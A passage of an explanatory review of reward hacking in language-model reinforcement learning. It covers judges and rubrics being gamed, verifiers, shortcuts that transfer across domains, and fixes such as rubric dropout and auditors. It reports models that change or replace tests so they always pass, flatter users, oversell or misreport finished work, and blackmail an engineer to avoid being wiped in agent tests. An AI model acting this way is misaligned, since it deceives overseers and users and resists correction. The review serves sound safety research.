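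Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit was wrong. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way.

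The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. Suppose a rubric for the non-compete memo includes the criterion "Identifies which state's law governs and explains why".

- The judge credits a memo that names the state but gives no explanation (36% of cases).
- It credits a memo that never says which law governs, because the answer seems implied (35%).
- It credits a memo that discusses conflicts between state laws in general (29%).

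The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix was nearly the same.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence on tests that differed from the training questions. They graded an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with both the training judge and a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. If the training judge had only been too generous by a fixed amount, its score would have fallen too. Late in training, the model's responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

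*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted known biases in a judge to find out which weaknesses a model discovers first. A response earned its ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if it contained a target feature: certain words, a benevolent tone, praise of itself or a particular layout. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with each bias on two datasets, for eight runs in total. The model exploited the bias in six runs, starting between steps 68 and 478, but not in the other two, perhaps because the feature was too rare.

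The model exploited a bias sooner when good responses were already more likely to have the rewarded feature. On health questions, good responses were about as likely as bad ones to have the rewarded tone, and hacking began at step 68. Self-praise was less common in good responses than in bad ones, and hacking began at step 460. How quickly a feature then spread depended on how easily the model could produce it. When asked to use each feature, the model succeeded at least 95% of the time with words, tone and self-praise but only 66% of the time with the layout, which spread most slowly.

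This is a problem for checks based on signs of good work. If careful memos usually contain more citations, a model that improves at writing memos will also cite more, so a judge's bias towards citations is likely to be among the first weaknesses the model finds.

### Hacking an incomplete rubric

Even a perfect judge would apply whatever rubric the developer gave it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared responses from the original medical model with those from the model trained under the strong judge. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them.

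On a seven-point scale, ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 points, while those for factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Even if the judges without rubrics dislike long answers, that would not easily explain the fall in factual correctness. The responses also contained more false claims as training went on.

The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward responses for including things, such as a fact or a disclaimer. These inclusion criteria carried about 90% of the total weight, while criteria for avoiding errors and other faults carried less than 9%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

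The imbalance is hard to avoid. A lawyer can list the authorities that a memo on the non-compete clause should discuss, but can't list every way to misstate what they decided. HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, has a milder version of this imbalance, with 76% of the weight on things to include. The model's score on HealthBench was still improving at the end of training under the strong judge, even though judges without rubrics preferred the original model. So a developer who evaluates a rubric-trained model with another rubric may miss the problem.

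Together, the two kinds of hacking lowered overall quality, as rated without rubrics. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The stronger judge reduced the decline by more than half in both fields but did not eliminate it.

### Training against deliberately degraded verifiers

These studies use panels of language models in place of the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) has a model explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, and there are 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision and calculate the true reward. That reward is high when an explanation cites all of those features and no others.

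The researchers then degraded this verifier in seven ways and trained a four-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every output. Before training, they also measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score. Ties count as half an error, so a verifier that always scores both the same has a selection error of 0.5.

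| Verifier used in training | Selection error before training | True score after training (0.731 at the start) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only whether the relevant features are included | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
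| Treats some related features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two verifiers that ignored irrelevant features. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features when only three mattered. With the verifier that checked only the decision, the model stopped learning almost immediately because every explanation passed, and 137 of the 150 updates carried no training signal. Random misreadings weakened learning, but errors that left the ranking of explanations mostly intact did little harm.

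The memo script has both of the first two problems. Its selection error on any two passing memos is exactly 0.5, the same as chance, and it rewards padding until the model has learned the format.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarize the loss of true reward with a simple formula:

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

Here $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of updates that carry signal. $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. If $s=0.2$ and $u=0.6$, the formula predicts a loss of 0.22 from an optimistic verifier and 0.09 from a pessimistic one. A developer choosing between imperfect checkers should therefore prefer the stricter one.

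The exact numbers don't generalize. In ten further runs with different software and models, the verifier that checked for sufficient features always caused a loss, but it was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Optimistic verifiers were again more harmful than pessimistic ones, but how much more was very uncertain. The task is also much narrower than legal writing.

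### Fixes and the errors they address

Most fixes target only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against triggerable false positives during reinforcement learning. Each study covered one task or a few models.

False negatives are the easiest errors to reduce. A small model can recheck any response that an answer matcher rejects. In one study, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The team did not report how often the second checker wrongly accepted an answer, so the fix may add false positives.

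Models hack stronger judges less, as the medical and science runs show, but a stronger judge can't supply missing criteria. Developers can also train a judge on the triggers that fool it. In Gupta and Joshi's review, this cut the average number of false positives in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. A new search still found triggers that fooled the improved judge between 9% and 31% of the time. Occasional scores from a correct verifier help less. Egashira and colleagues had to use one on every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

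**Randomly dropping criteria** also targets the judge's mistakes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric hacking as overfitting to a single estimate of what matters. *Rubric Dropout* applies a standard remedy for overfitting by removing a random part of the rubric at each step and scoring all responses to a prompt on the criteria that remain. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time, while a response that is better on many criteria still scores well.

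When half the criteria were dropped, the eight-billion-parameter model's average late score from the stronger judge rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Quality still declined, but more slowly, falling 16.4 points from its peak in science, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The smallest model gained nothing in medicine at this setting, and the larger model did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, possibly because it concentrated training on the criteria the model was learning to game.

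Dropping criteria at random works less well when some are duplicates. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each is dropped independently with 50% probability, both are removed only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block removes both half the time, and this version scored higher in both domains at every model size. Neither version helps with a fault that no criterion mentions.

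**Added checks** work well when the developer knows the exploit. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks on a simulated phone. Its structured verifier compares exact details such as email identifiers with a reference, checks the order and timing of actions, and uses a judge model only for free text. On 450 runs that people had labelled, 99% of those the verifier accepted were real successes, compared with only 53% for a judge model alone.

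Even this verifier was exploited at first, when an agent learned during reinforcement learning to overwhelm the judge by filling its messages with meaningless code. The team added a general check of writing style, which stopped the exploit in later experiments. Similarly, the developer could look up every cited case in a legal database and use a judge only to check whether the case supports the claim. That would catch invented cases, but real cases that don't support the claim could still get through.

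**Repairing rubrics before training** addresses missing and vague criteria. In *Rubric Armor* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues have one model write a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. A second model confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy at picking the better of two responses was 70.1% with rubrics generated from a single prompt and 77.1% with repaired rubrics. The number of criteria per rubric hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria.

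Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. This suggests that these models padded their answers less, but the researchers did not track hacking during training. The method also depends on the attacking model thinking of a fault and the second model recognizing it. In law, both might accept the same misreading of a case.

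Automated detection can show a developer when to stop training. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and compares early responses with later ones. Without being told which biases they had planted, the agent detected hacking in all six affected runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six. The comparison used only hacked runs, each with a single planted bias, so it doesn't measure false alarms or performance on the mix of biases in an ordinary judge.

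*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge. The researchers show the model the rubric, let it write responses, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This gap in likelihood shrinks while the model is learning what the rubric requires. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, although the training reward kept rising. A developer could stop training when the gap stops shrinking. But this method uses the rubric as its standard of quality, so it would not detect faults that the rubric leaves out.

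## How shortcuts spread from one domain to another

So far, each model has gamed the checker it trained against. The developer's model could also carry a shortcut from mathematics into the memos. The script would not have caused that shortcut and would not catch it. Early experiments on bad habits that appear outside training used video games, and the reward in those experiments wasn't faulty.

### A wrong goal under a correct reward

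In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, an agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The reward was correct, giving 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

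Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new setting. Their definition has two parts. The agent earns a low reward in the new setting, and its behaviour $\tau$ still looks directed at some goal:

$$\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\;>\;\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left side measures how well the behaviour fits an agent that pursues some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals. The right side does the same for policies $d$ that don't pursue a goal. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each goal or policy.

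A success rate can easily hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023) found that a policy that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got the randomly placed coin 55.5% of the time by running into it. The trained agent did only 3.6 percentage points better, perhaps just because it had learned to avoid dying.

More varied training helps. Goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But in a maze game with cheese in one corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped using location as a guide. All these remedies also require a correct reward in the levels where the two goals lead to different behavior. The developer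 has no such reward for the memos, where the goals differ, because no lawyer grades them.

Goal misgeneralization differs from reward hacking, in which the reward itself is wrong. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* that reward hacking is visible during training, while a misgeneralized goal shows only when conditions change. The developer could face both problems. If the model writes a derivation that doesn't lead to its answer, a mathematician can find the fault in the training record. But if the model has learned to produce whatever an answer key would accept, its mathematical answers will be the same as if its goal were to be right, so the record will show no fault. The difference would appear only in tasks without an answer key, such as writing a memo.

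### When breaking a rule pays

A reward can also measure the work accurately and still teach a shortcut, if it doesn't account for rules about how to do the work. Shen (2026) built such tasks in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. In one, an agent has to finish computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software doesn't enforce the limit. Extra requests get more real work done, so an agent that breaks the rule earns a higher reward even though the reward measures the work correctly.

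Shen calls this a reward-context conflict and defines it by two conditions. Let $V(\tau)$ be the reward for a run $\tau$, minus a fixed baseline, and let $C$ be the set of runs that follow the rules. First, some run in $C$ must complete the task with $V(\tau)\ge 0$, so that the agent can do what it was asked. Second, the best run that breaks a rule must earn more than the best run that follows them all:

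$$V_c^*=\max_{\tau\in C}V(\tau)\;<\;\max_{\tau\notin C}V(\tau)=V_s^*$$

A profitable violation is a run that breaks a rule and earns more than any compliant run could.

Shen used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on tasks whose instructions always stated the rules. When only 25% of the training tasks contained a conflict, the model at first learned the shortcut more slowly. At a matched stage of training, it committed profitable violations in 18.8% of its attempts at the computing task, compared with 81.3% for a model whose training tasks all had conflicts. But after 128 updates, the model trained on the 25% mixture reached 97.9%, or 47 of 48 attempts. On a second task that also involved limited resources, it reached 83.3%.

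As a remedy, Shen subtracted a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any run that broke a rule at any point. The table compares the starting model with two trained versions on the computing task. Work done is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Starting model | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profitable violations under the limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
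| Tasks completed without any violation under the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when extra requests were allowed | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A developer who compared only the amount of work would pick the middle model. The model trained with the penalty still used the extra requests when it had permission, so it had not simply learned to avoid them in all cases.

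For the best compliant run to earn more than the best violation, the penalty must exceed the shortcut's advantage:

$$\lambda>V_s^*-V_c^*$$

If the best compliant run earns 0.7 and the best rule-breaking run earns 1.0, any penalty above 0.3 makes the compliant run score higher. Shen used $\lambda=1$. A large enough penalty doesn't guarantee that training will find the best compliant run, and the model trained with the penalty still broke a rule in 8.3% of its restricted attempts.

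Shen's program detects every violation, because it keeps a full record of each run. A simple extension shows what happens with a worse detector. The average penalty then falls more heavily on violations by only $\lambda J$, where $J$ is again 1 minus the detector's two error rates. The condition becomes

$$\lambda>\frac{V_s^*-V_c^*}{J}\qquad\text{if } J>0$$

A detector that misses half the violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant runs has $J=0.4$, so the penalty for a shortcut worth 0.3 must exceed 0.75. The memo script never detects a citation to a case that doesn't support the claim, so $J$ is zero for that violation and no penalty is large enough.

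A model trained to follow rules where a program can check them may also follow rules elsewhere. Shen tested this on 32 new tasks, of a kind the models had not trained on, in which the rules changed partway through. In one example, the agent obtains a validation report and approval for its work, and then the owner changes the validation rule. The work is still correct, but the agent needs a new report and new approval before publishing. Both models did all the work, but the model trained on work alone completed 53.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 89.1% for the model trained with the penalty.

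Some of the 36-point gap may be damage that the penalty prevented, because training on work alone made the model worse at following rules in the original tasks. Transfer was weaker between less similar tasks. One model was trained with the penalty on a software repair task, where breaking the rules meant publishing misleading test reports. On the resource task, it then committed profitable violations in 27.4% of attempts, compared with 45.2% for a model trained on repair without the penalty.

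The result is encouraging for the developer but limited. All the new tasks stated their rules, and the agent could follow them by taking definite steps, such as requesting a new report. A rule like "do not cite a case for more than it decided" requires legal judgement instead. Shen's model is also small, and stronger models might start with better habits.

### From one coding task to another

The shortcut itself can also carry over. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle to study the smallest such transfer, from one coding task to another. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target value, and it can edit both its solution file and the file that tests it. The training reward depends on passing the test and on basic formatting. The researchers can also calculate the true reward exactly by checking the arithmetic.

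Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of puzzles, almost always by changing the test so that it accepted anything. Llama-3.1-8B still didn't cheat. The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, the coding benchmark, where it means copying expected values from the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

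A filter based on passing the test therefore kept exactly the examples that taught models to cheat. If the script is the only filter, the developer runs the same risk when fine-tuning on another model's mathematics solutions or memos.

### From code to flattery

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, report transfer between much less similar domains. They studied three shortcuts:

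- In code gaming, the model writes programs that pass visible tests without solving the problem, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs.
- Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.
- Length bias means writing longer responses because the reward model favours them.

Researchers trained a model, called the Hacker, to exploit a fixed reward model in one domain and then measured its behaviour in all three domains. Training on code gaming alone raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning against the reward model for sycophancy raised Llama-2-7B's sycophancy from the same 36.2% to 71.8%. Training on code gaming, which never rewarded flattery, therefore raised sycophancy by more than half as much as direct training did.

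In a legal memo, sycophancy could mean telling a client who wants to enforce the non-compete clause that the courts will enforce it. That would be the kind of shortcut transfer the developer fears.

The experiment probably overstates the risk in ordinary training, though. The Hacker was also rewarded for responses that a detector, the Auditor, misclassified as genuine, so it was practising evasion as well as code gaming, and evasion may be what carried over. Training a model on the same coding problems with tests that it couldn't game would help show whether cheating caused the rise in sycophancy, because reinforcement learning might raise sycophancy for other reasons.

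The Auditor transferred less well than the cheating did. It uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate whether a response is genuine or an exploit. Beigi and colleagues measured its accuracy with the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, where chance is 0.5. An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length bias scored 0.75 to 0.77 on the other, but transfer to or from code gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62. An Auditor both trained and tested on code gaming scored 0.84.

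Even a weak detector can be useful during training. Beigi and colleagues multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's confidence that the response was genuine, so suspected exploits received little reward.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Code gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
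| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

The developer can most easily collect examples of cheating in code, where a program can confirm them. An Auditor trained on such examples would remove some sycophancy, but much less than one trained on sycophancy itself.

Cheating in code and flattery may still have something in common despite the detector's weak transfer, because the Auditor looks inside the reward model rather than the model that is cheating. Meek and colleagues looked inside a model that cheats, Qwen3.5-27B. They gave it programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating. They found a direction in its internal activations that separated moments when it decided to cheat from moments when it declined. They then changed the activations along that direction while the model worked, a technique called steering.

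Steering the model away from cheating, using directions found in coding tasks, also reduced cheating on everyday language tasks once the researchers had readjusted the steering strength. Steering towards cheating made characters in short stories lie more often when honesty would put them at a disadvantage. Steering away from it made them somewhat more honest, but the effect was smaller. These results suggest that cheating in code and dishonesty in prose share some internal mechanisms, at least in this model. Shortcuts could therefore spread from one domain to another, although the experiment did not test whether this happens during training.

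### A toolkit of tricks or a general drive

A model could carry shortcuts to a new task in two ways. It might have learned particular tricks that happen to work there too, or it might have learned to look for whatever earns reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the second as more worrying because it isn't tied to any one loophole. In July 2026, researchers published an experiment on two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, that favours the first explanation.

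The team trained both models with reinforcement learning on varied coding environments that they could cheat, without telling them that cheats existed. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. When the team built an environment whose tests the model could not overwrite, GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

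The models also cheated more often in some environments they had not trained on. These included coding problems with impossible tests, a chess game against a strong program, and a set of mostly simple tasks with gameable scoring, many of which did not involve code. But they did poorly in other environments where cheating would have increased their reward. In a maze task, they rarely looked for a file containing the reward function, which they could have found and exploited. Tests for broad misalignment (see the next section) showed almost no change. The team concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, but no general drive to maximize reward.

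The team considers several other explanations for the limited spread, which the evidence supports to different degrees.

Kimi may have had too little training. It was hard to train and cheated less, so a longer or better-tuned run might have changed its behaviour more. This explanation is weaker for GPT-OSS, which cheated reliably in training but still generalized unevenly.

Nearly all the training environments involved software, and the models cheated most on software tasks. But their cheating also increased on tasks without code, so they had learned something broader than how to tamper with tests.

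Cheating might spread less when a model needs many different tricks, because it learns when to use each one. A model that repeats one trick might instead come to treat cheating as its general approach. Khalifa's models learned a few fixed tricks, and their cheating carried over, but only to other coding tasks. The team calls this explanation somewhat post hoc. Researchers could test it by training copies of one model on either one trick or many, with the same number of updates.

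In a number-guessing task, both models took the most highly rewarded action whenever they discovered it, but they seldom explored enough to find it. In the maze, they likewise exploited the reward file the few times they found it. A slight penalty for long responses during training may have discouraged them from exploring.

The last explanation has the most direct support, and it weakens the team's conclusion. The team argues that a general drive would have produced fairly even gains wherever there was a reward to game. But a model with such a drive would also show uneven gains if it was bad at finding opportunities. Describing the scoring rule in the prompt of every new task could separate the two explanations. If cheating then rose everywhere, the model had been failing to find opportunities. If it rose only where a familiar trick worked, the toolkit explanation would gain support.

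The need to search may also explain why Beigi and colleagues found so much more transfer. A model has to explore to find a reward file, but it can agree with a user or write a longer answer without discovering anything. If this is right, the developer should expect the first shortcuts to reach the memos to be ones that need no searching, such as stating a weak conclusion confidently or not mentioning a gap in the research. This is only a hypothesis, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the models and the Hacker's practice at evasion.

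### Overselling in real work

Users have reported similar behaviour from frontier models on work that is hard to check. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research describes months of work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models often oversold results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program could not easily check.

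In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks concurrently. The model added new versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, and did not mention that most of the requested change was missing.

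Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking. He thinks it comes from a jumble of habits that did well in training, not from a coherent plan to deceive. These are one person's observations, and he often pushed the models to their limits. Newer models have since replaced both. He gave about a 70% chance that the specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree.

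A more controlled test from October 2026 found overselling in newer models. Epoch AI, a research group, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a method for training language models. The benchmark was a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for training time, and Fable 5 achieved none.

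Both models raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, which would make even a useless method look better by luck. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were. The scores were easy to measure, but someone had to read the working notes to discover how the models had obtained them. The write-ups are the closer parallel to the developer's memos, because most of their sentences were accurate but their omissions were misleading.

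Neither report shows that the behaviour came from another domain. Greenblatt's main guess is that hard-to-check tasks were graded badly during training. In that case, overselling would be ordinary reward hacking within a domain that had little supervision. He adds that poor generalization from other tasks may also contribute. Only the companies that trained these models could compare them with otherwise identical models trained without the rewards in mathematics and code.

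### Failures of skill

The models might have been unable to do the work or recognize that they had failed. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the repeated runs reflected deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Greenblatt says he often can't tell a bad motive from a lack of ability. For example, a model that quietly relaxes a difficult requirement may not understand why the requirement mattered.

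The models sometimes had the information they left out, so lack of skill doesn't explain every case. In Epoch AI's test, both models' working notes show they recognized that repeating runs would falsely inflate their scores. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had followed all of its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Another time, a model ran a script to set up some new computers. The script reported errors, but the model told him that the job was done. When he asked about the computers later, it knew that the script had failed.

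Admissions like these are weaker evidence than they seem, because the question itself may have prompted them. Greenblatt found that asking a model to look for issues sometimes led it to assume there must be one. To rule this out, someone would have to ask the same question about work that was complete and count the false admissions.

A model that was merely bad at judging its own work should sometimes underrate it, but Greenblatt almost never saw one express doubt about the quality of what it had done. Some of this tendency to oversell may come from pretraining text, since published papers and company reports also tend to present results favourably.

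A model may also take shortcuts because it lacks the skill to solve a problem honestly. Khalifa and colleagues saw o4-mini cheat occasionally when it could not find a correct answer, and Greenblatt found cheating much more common on very hard tasks without a clean programmatic score. Better models should therefore cheat less on any fixed set of tasks, even if their underlying habits stay the same, and cheat again when users give them harder ones. If the developer's model improves at law, the lawyer should test it for concealed gaps on questions it still can't answer.

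## When values carry over and when they do not

If the model doesn't mention a gap in a legal memo, some reward may have taught it to leave such gaps out. Or it may have learned nothing about candour in legal work, because no reward covered it, and may simply be writing the way its pretraining text makes likely. Anthropic traced the most alarming behaviour of its Claude 4 models to a similar lack of training.

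### Safety training that covered only chat

The behaviour appeared in tests of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. In one fictional scenario, an agent reads that an engineer is about to wipe it and also finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

- The safety rewards had encouraged such behaviour by accident.
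- The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training for technical skill.
- The safety training, nearly all of it chat, had taught the model nothing about situations like this, so it reverted to its pretraining prior.

They think the third is largely responsible. In their view, the model treats the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way fiction about AI usually goes. Two results support this. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the name. The researchers also changed the prior by training a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs, none written to resemble the tests, and then on ordinary chat. This model misbehaved much less than one trained only on the chat.

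The evidence against the second explanation is weaker, and that explanation matters most to the developer, whose only accurate reward is for mathematics. Kutasov and colleagues point out that good behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, but the run they describe used tasks that target harmlessness, so it doesn't show what rewards for mathematics and code would do alone.

If the third explanation is right, the developer should consider the pretraining prior for a legal memo, which is probably mixed. Internal memos to a senior lawyer usually point out weaknesses, while briefs filed in court argue for one side. A client who says which answer it hopes for may push the model towards writing something more like a brief.

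### Demonstrations and reasons

Anthropic first trained on near-copies of the tests. Claude generated scenarios in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent refused to act unethically. They then trained on other data. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

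| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every transcript in the first set showed the right action in a situation much like the test, yet training on them reduced misconduct by only a third. To get responses with better reasoning, the researchers added instructions about honesty and respect for rules to the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before a conversation, then deleted them before training. In the resulting transcripts, the agent was more likely to explain why it should decline, instead of just ignoring the opportunity to misbehave.

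The advice data looked much less like the tests. The user faced the dilemma, and the model only discussed it. Three million tokens of this advice still worked as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model trained on it did best in a broader automated assessment of misconduct. (A later section discusses how training on a test spoils it as a measurement.)

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways at once.

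The choice of filter also affects the results. When the researchers selected near-copies by their scores from the preference model used in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the results were worse than 15%. They think the model was poorly calibrated about good behaviour for an agent. A developer who selects example memos with a script should not expect better results.

The training setting also made a difference. In another experiment, the researchers took chat tasks that teach harmlessness, left the users' requests unchanged, and added definitions of tools that the model never needed. They also made the system prompts more varied and complex. Mixing in these tasks made misconduct fall slightly but significantly faster on the agent tests. Because the researchers made both changes together, the tools may account for only part of the effect. Superficial features of the prompt seem to affect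 whether a model applies what it learned, which is also a likely reason Shen's models carried rule-following from some tool workflows to others.

### Rewarding good conduct in one domain

An OpenAI experiment from June 2026 is closer to the developer's arrangement, because it put a demanding reward in one domain and measured behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations. The reward favoured traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. Each conversation had its own criteria for what a good response should do and avoid, so the reward worked much like a rubric. A comparison model trained on standard data alone, with the same amount of computing power.

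The model with the health data did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. After a correction for the number of tests, 14 of the gains were statistically significant, and so was one decline. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points. Four of the evaluations appear below; higher scores are better.

| Evaluation | Standard training | With 5% health data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
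| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behaviour | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant, p = 0.27) |

In a further experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues showed that the gains depended on the content of the reward. They used conversations from twelve domains, including law and health. Rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved 7 of 10 representative evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness and instruction following on the same conversations improved none.

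This is a problem for the developer, because a reward for correct final answers in mathematics doesn't test candour. If the OpenAI result applies, the strong domain has to be one where somebody grades the conduct that the developer wants elsewhere. That domain doesn't have to be law, and a small share of the training may be enough.

Part of the improvement came from greater caution. On the alignment evaluations, the beneficial-trait model, which was trained on all twelve domains, refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. In everyday chat, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases where neither model refused. The beneficial-trait model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

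That average somewhat overstates how well the values carried over, because seven of the 20 evaluations measured the trained traits directly. The average gain was 0.199 on those seven and 0.061 on the other thirteen. The gain was −0.003 for deception in written reasoning and 0.002 for scheming (covertly breaking rules or underperforming on purpose). The advantage on these two, which are close to what the developer cares about, disappeared once refusals were set aside.

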